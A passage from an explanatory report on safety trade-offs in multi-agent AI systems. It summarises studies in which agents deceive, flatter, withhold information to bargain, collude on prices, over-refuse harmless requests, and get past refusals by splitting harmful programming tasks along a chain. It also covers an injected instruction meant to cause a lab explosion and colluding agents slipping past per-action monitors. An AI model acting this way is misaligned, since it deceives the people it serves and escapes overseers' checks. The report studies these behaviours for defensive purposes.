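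A language model then scored every answer from 0 to 4 on four behaviours: puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), incendiary tone, aggressiveness towards others, and sycophancy. The over-competition score is the average of these four scores. In a third version, a "fair judge" commented on the quality of the answers after each round of the threatened debate.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | Threat and fair judge |
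|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat made agents more combative on every task, especially those without a single correct answer. Most of the increase came from puffery, aggressiveness and, in the essays, an incendiary tone. Factual claims became much less reliable, while accuracy on search questions fell comparatively little.

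The fair judge calmed the debate and restored some of the lost factuality, but it halved accuracy on search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. Another possible reason is that the judge was told to score how confident an answer was, as well as how likely it was to be right, and was not given the correct answer. The way accuracy was measured may also have contributed, because a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer, which favours responses that mention several possibilities. Without a test of the same judge in an ordinary debate, it's hard to say which explanation is right.

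Judges can also introduce incentives. A judge that always favoured one agent made the agents more sycophantic. When the agents themselves voted on which proposal was worst, they debated less aggressively, but their votes became more strategic over the rounds. For essays, the score for blaming another agent to protect oneself rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

### What an observer could measure

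The instructions don't settle which pattern the agents follow, so the firm has to look at what they do. One simple measure is how often an agent truthfully answers another's request for information. In Yadav and colleagues' test, o3 truthfully answered 60% of requests and GPT-5-mini 45%. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77% but still completed almost nothing, because it rarely submitted tasks that were ready. A group that fails through incompetence can therefore look, from its results, as if its members were competing.

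Yadav and colleagues separated the two causes by having software take over one side of the exchange. The table gives each group's output as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Agents ask and share | Software asks, agents share | Agents ask, software shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
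| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Agents running o3 did nearly everything right once software shared the information for them, so their problem was sharing, which fits their notes about bargaining. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, but its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests automatically. The volume of requests may have overwhelmed it, in which case the drop would not show a refusal to cooperate.

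Another tested measure is to compare an agent's reports with the truth, which exposed the first drone's false values. This requires someone to know the truth, so the firm could give an agent a few facts that the firm already knows and check what reaches the other agents.

An observer could also watch how agents respond when a partner deviates. Fish and colleagues and Lee found that sellers' agents often barely reacted to a price cut, so a lack of retaliation does not prove that agents are competing. The firm could run a similar test on cooperating agents by making one withhold its notes for a round, though this is only a suggestion. The partner is probably cooperating if it keeps sharing, but it is trading if it stops until it gets something in return.

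If a debate's decision changes with the number of agents, their titles or their tone, as in Mao and colleagues' tests, that is a sign of conformity. A contest for survival might have the opposite effect, making a debater keep its answer despite good evidence against it. To check for this, the firm could show the same evidence to a copy of that agent outside the debate and see whether the copy changes its answer. Ma and colleagues scored the agents' language but not their willingness to concede, so this effect is also untested.

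The firm should run any such test with the rewards its agents will actually face. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number substantially changed how much five commercial models cooperated, although in theory it should make no difference. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one.

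## Why a safeguard for one pattern can weaken another

Suppose the firm lets all the agents involved in its laptop purchase write to one another. Its own agents can then correct the mistake about memory before anyone places an order, but the sellers' agents can agree with one another on a price. The firm could instead let only its own agents write to one another, but they could then agree to skip a check.

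Besides communication, the firm has to decide how suspicious and how alike its agents should be, and who should govern them. The table shows what each choice can help and harm. Entries marked "Measured" are effects that researchers found by comparing agents or groups that differed in that respect, though often in only one or two studies, and the other entries are arguments.

| Choice | Pattern | What it can help | What it can harm |
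|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicion | Cooperation | Agents obey fewer malicious instructions (measured) | Agents refuse harmless requests (measured) |
| | Competition | Buyers believe fewer false claims | Agents mistake conflicting instructions for sabotage |
| | Debate | A liar persuades fewer agents (measured) | A correct dissenter persuades fewer agents |
| More communication | Cooperation | Agents overlook less information (measured) | Bad messages spread further (measured) |
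| | Competition | Agents in conflict can agree to a truce | Sellers agree on high prices (measured) |
| | Debate | Agents correct mistakes (measured) | Agents abandon correct answers (measured) |
| More similar agents | Cooperation | Agents follow the same conventions (measured) | Workers and checkers share blind spots |
| | Competition | Truces are easier to reach | Sellers keep prices high more easily (measured) |
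| | Debate | No dishonest newcomer joins (measured) | No honest newcomer corrects the group (measured) |
| One organisation governs all the agents | Cooperation | It can repair the whole workflow | One faulty instruction can reach every agent |
| | Competition | It can stop agents from sabotaging each other | Sellers lose their reason to undercut |
| | Debate | It can inspect every debater | Nobody independent checks the result |

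### What suspicion costs

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, using OpenAI models from 2024. After work began, one agent received a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion.

The researchers tried two defences on every agent. One was a general instruction to beware of suspicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request about something unrelated. Each had a passive version, in which agents only had to resist, and an active version, in which they also tried to stop the spread.

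To measure cooperation, the researchers sent agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they followed.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% | −34.8 points |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% | −26.4 points |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | +0.4 points |
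| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | +0.5 points |

The instructions made agents much less cooperative, but the vaccines did not. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests that agents followed fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion and left cooperation at 91.7%. Better security therefore doesn't always reduce cooperation. The vaccine may have preserved it because an example of a malicious request helps agents recognise one better than a general warning does.

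The passive vaccine's average security gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the active vaccine's is not. Peigné and colleagues used only simple attacks, and an agent's willingness to follow odd requests is an imperfect measure of how well it works with others.

### Why the right level of suspicion varies

Suppose an agent receives 100 messages that contradict its beliefs. Rejecting an honest message does 1 unit of harm, and accepting a malicious one does 20. Accepting all 100 does less harm than rejecting them all if one is malicious (20 units versus 99), but more if ten are (200 versus 90).

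An agent that can't tell honest messages from malicious ones should be trusting inside the firm, where lies are rare, and suspicious among sellers, where they may be common. A check that accepts 90% of honest messages and 10% of malicious ones would do better in both settings, with an expected loss of 11.9 units when one message is malicious and 29 when ten are.

Anthropic makes a similar argument from two of its August 2026 tests. In the test with the lying scout, an agent did badly if it trusted false reports. In the other, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew facts that favoured the better one.

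Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical would protect them from the scout but make them more likely to ignore a lone agent with the decisive fact. Making them more open would do the reverse. This is plausible, but neither test varied how sceptical the agents were. Mythos 5 also did well on both tests, so a better model may do better at both tasks. Scepticism also can't explain a failure in which the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it.

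Anthropic suggests making trust depend on the source, as courts do when they discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. The firm's agents could then require more proof for a seller's claim about its warranty than for an engineer's note about memory.

Too much suspicion can also turn a misunderstanding into a conflict, as it did among the three agents porting one program to different languages. A general warning about hostile agents might have made that conflict worse.

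### No structure was best at everything

The way agents are connected also affects how easily someone can misuse them. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* examines what happens when a user asks cooperating agents to do something harmful. The researchers compared 13 arrangements on browser, programming and desktop tasks, mainly using GPT-4o. The arrangements differed in how agents divided the work, who could message whom and how much each agent saw of the others' records.

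The table shows six of the arrangements. "Harm" is the share of harmful requests the agents completed, and "success" is the share of ordinary tasks they completed. The table omits success on desktop tasks because it was almost zero in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Browser harm | Browser success | Programming harm | Programming success | Desktop harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
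| Coordinator directing one worker step by step | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Four peers | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |
| Four peers with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% | 18.2% |

No arrangement had both the lowest harm and the highest success on browser or programming tasks. Directing one worker step by step was the safest arrangement for browser tasks. On programming tasks it had the highest success, but it completed more than twice as many harmful requests as a single agent. Peers with shared memory did well on browser tasks but had the highest harm on desktop tasks, although that was only 8 of 44 requests.

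Dividing a task among agents can hide its purpose. GPT-4o refused 84.4% of harmful programming requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 8.1% when it worked in a chain. The later agents in the chain received what looked like an ordinary specification. Some still refused, but not enough to make up the difference.

The chain was also the arrangement that best limited the damage from false facts in Yu and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different model and different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a firm that chose a chain to limit the spread of false information could make it easier for a user to get the agents to write harmful code.

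Sharing more information had no consistent effect. When agents could see each other's full records, harm rose in four comparisons, fell in one and stayed the same in one. None of the changes is large enough to rule out chance. In their summary of *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the researchers say they cannot yet predict the effects of changing a system's structure.

The choice of structure may matter less with newer models. GPT-5.4, which also resisted the browser requests, completed no harmful programming requests in any arrangement tested. On desktop tasks, however, even strong models became more vulnerable when one agent simply delegated work to another.

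Cutting off communication between agents can also fail to stop collusion, and it can make a conflict harder to end. Anthropic's sellers still matched prices without a private channel. The agents that fought over the program had to explain their goals before they could agree to a truce.

### Similar agents agree, and fail, together

Agents running the same model can make the same choices even in creative work. In a writing workshop that Anthropic set up, several agents gave their first stories the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

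Similarity between agents can also repeat a fault across a whole company. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that many agents can run from one specification. A flaw in that specification can then appear in every agent, whereas human employees don't all share the same habits.

But it is useful when agents need to follow the same convention, such as which way to move for an emergency vehicle. In debates, it keeps out newcomers whether or not they are honest.

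The firm could therefore use one model for the agents that must coordinate and another for the agent that checks them, as long as the checker is good enough at the task to recognise mistakes.

### What changes when no one controls every agent

Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

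Only an organisation that governs every agent can change the whole system without anyone else's consent. In the laptop purchase, the firm could give all its own agents a vaccine, read their private notes, delete their memories, replace their models or disconnect one of them. It can't do any of this to a seller's agent, but it can refuse to deal with that agent or ask the seller to accept controls through a contract or a marketplace's rules. On the open internet, the firm may not have a contract with the seller.

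Some ordinary business controls carry over to AI agents. Reid and colleagues mention giving each role only the permissions it needs, preventing one agent from both starting and approving an important action, and keeping records. Other controls work less well because the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent and an agent's identity may last only briefly. A short-lived identity also makes it harder to rely on reputation when dealing with another organisation's agents.

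Few companies seem to use the more complicated arrangements yet. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents deliberately. When customer-facing systems used several agents, they typically passed along the whole original request and ran only one agent at a time. This avoids much of the information loss seen in chains, but loses some of the benefits of working in parallel.

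### Full control does not ensure good results

An organisation can govern every agent without giving them the right rules. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated five business workflows, each inside a single organisation, and ran each with ten models.

| What the agents were doing | What went wrong | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating the same customer | Their combined payments exceeded the company's limit | 78.3% |
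| Getting information from a specialist for someone else | The requester received restricted data | 77.8% |
| Choosing who should review a contract | The contract bypassed the reviewer with the relevant policy | 62.1% |
| Passing on the status of a discount | The customer's email misstated whether the company had approved it or submitted it for approval | 25.3% |
| Investigating an incident that a powerful vice-president blamed on a supplier | The report wrongly blamed the supplier | 20.0% |

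In the last workflow, the rate was only 1.7% when an intern made the same false claim. A smaller test suggests that the vice-president's power over the investigating agent mattered more than the title, although that difference could be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues designed these workflows to expose particular failures, so the percentages don't measure how often real companies experience them. The results do show that agents can follow their individual limits and still break a rule that applies to all of them. In the workflow with restricted data, the specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did in 90 runs.

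An AI auditor then diagnosed the failures, and another agent changed the workflows. In retests with one model, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 runs. Attaching the requester's permissions to each request, for example, prevented disclosures in all 20 retests without stopping the task. Having no disclosures in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

The auditor reported 30 other problems in the repaired workflows, but the repairs may not have caused them. The auditor had also reported other problems in 33 of the 56 original runs that lacked the target failure.

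A safeguard that works for cooperation could do harm in a market. For the customer compensation workflow, Ma and colleagues recommend a shared record of payments, so that each agent can see what the others have paid. If the firm gave sellers' agents a shared record of every bid, those agents would have the information they need to match prices.

### Testing a group instead of its members

Testing agents one at a time would miss many of these effects. In the compensation workflow, an agent could pass a test of its own payment limit and still help the group exceed the company's limit. Testing GPT-4o alone would show that it completed 9.4% of harmful programming requests, but would miss the increase to 42.5% in a chain. Tests on ordinary tasks would not reveal this increase either, because the success rate was almost the same in both arrangements.

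Single-agent tests can still reveal part of a trade-off. Peigné and colleagues measured the loss of cooperation by sending requests to individual agents with recorded message histories. Anthropic's scout test also used one agent and scripted the reports from the others. These tests can show how readily an agent trusts a message, but not whether that level of trust suits its group.

A defence that works against one danger may also be useless against another. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested two defences that check each action an agent takes. On a programming task, these defences lowered a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points, but they gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. None of the four defences in the study worked against every type of attack. Colluding agents may be hard to catch this way because each action can look acceptable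 on its own.

ORBIT also lets researchers run such tests by changing agents' models and roles, who can message whom, what agents see of each other's records, the order in which they act, the attack and the defence. A test of all the trade-offs here would also have to vary the agents' payoffs and who controls each agent. *WeClawArena* (2026) includes agents that work for different users. In its trading task, these agents have to share views and vote on decisions without revealing their private strategies, so a test can check for both too little sharing and too much.

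Testing every combination would take about 38,400 runs. The four choices have two settings each, which gives 16 configurations. Testing each configuration with three patterns and four types of attack makes 192 combinations, and each combination needs about 200 runs to reliably detect a rise in harm from 10% to 20%.

The firm could start with its planned arrangement and change one choice at a time, measuring both harm and useful work. It should also test combinations that seem likely to interact. In programming tasks with GPT-4o, for example, shared memory raised harm from 17.5% to 23.8% when a coordinator directed four specialists, but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% when the agents worked as peers. If that difference is real, a firm that tested shared memory in only one of these arrangements would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.
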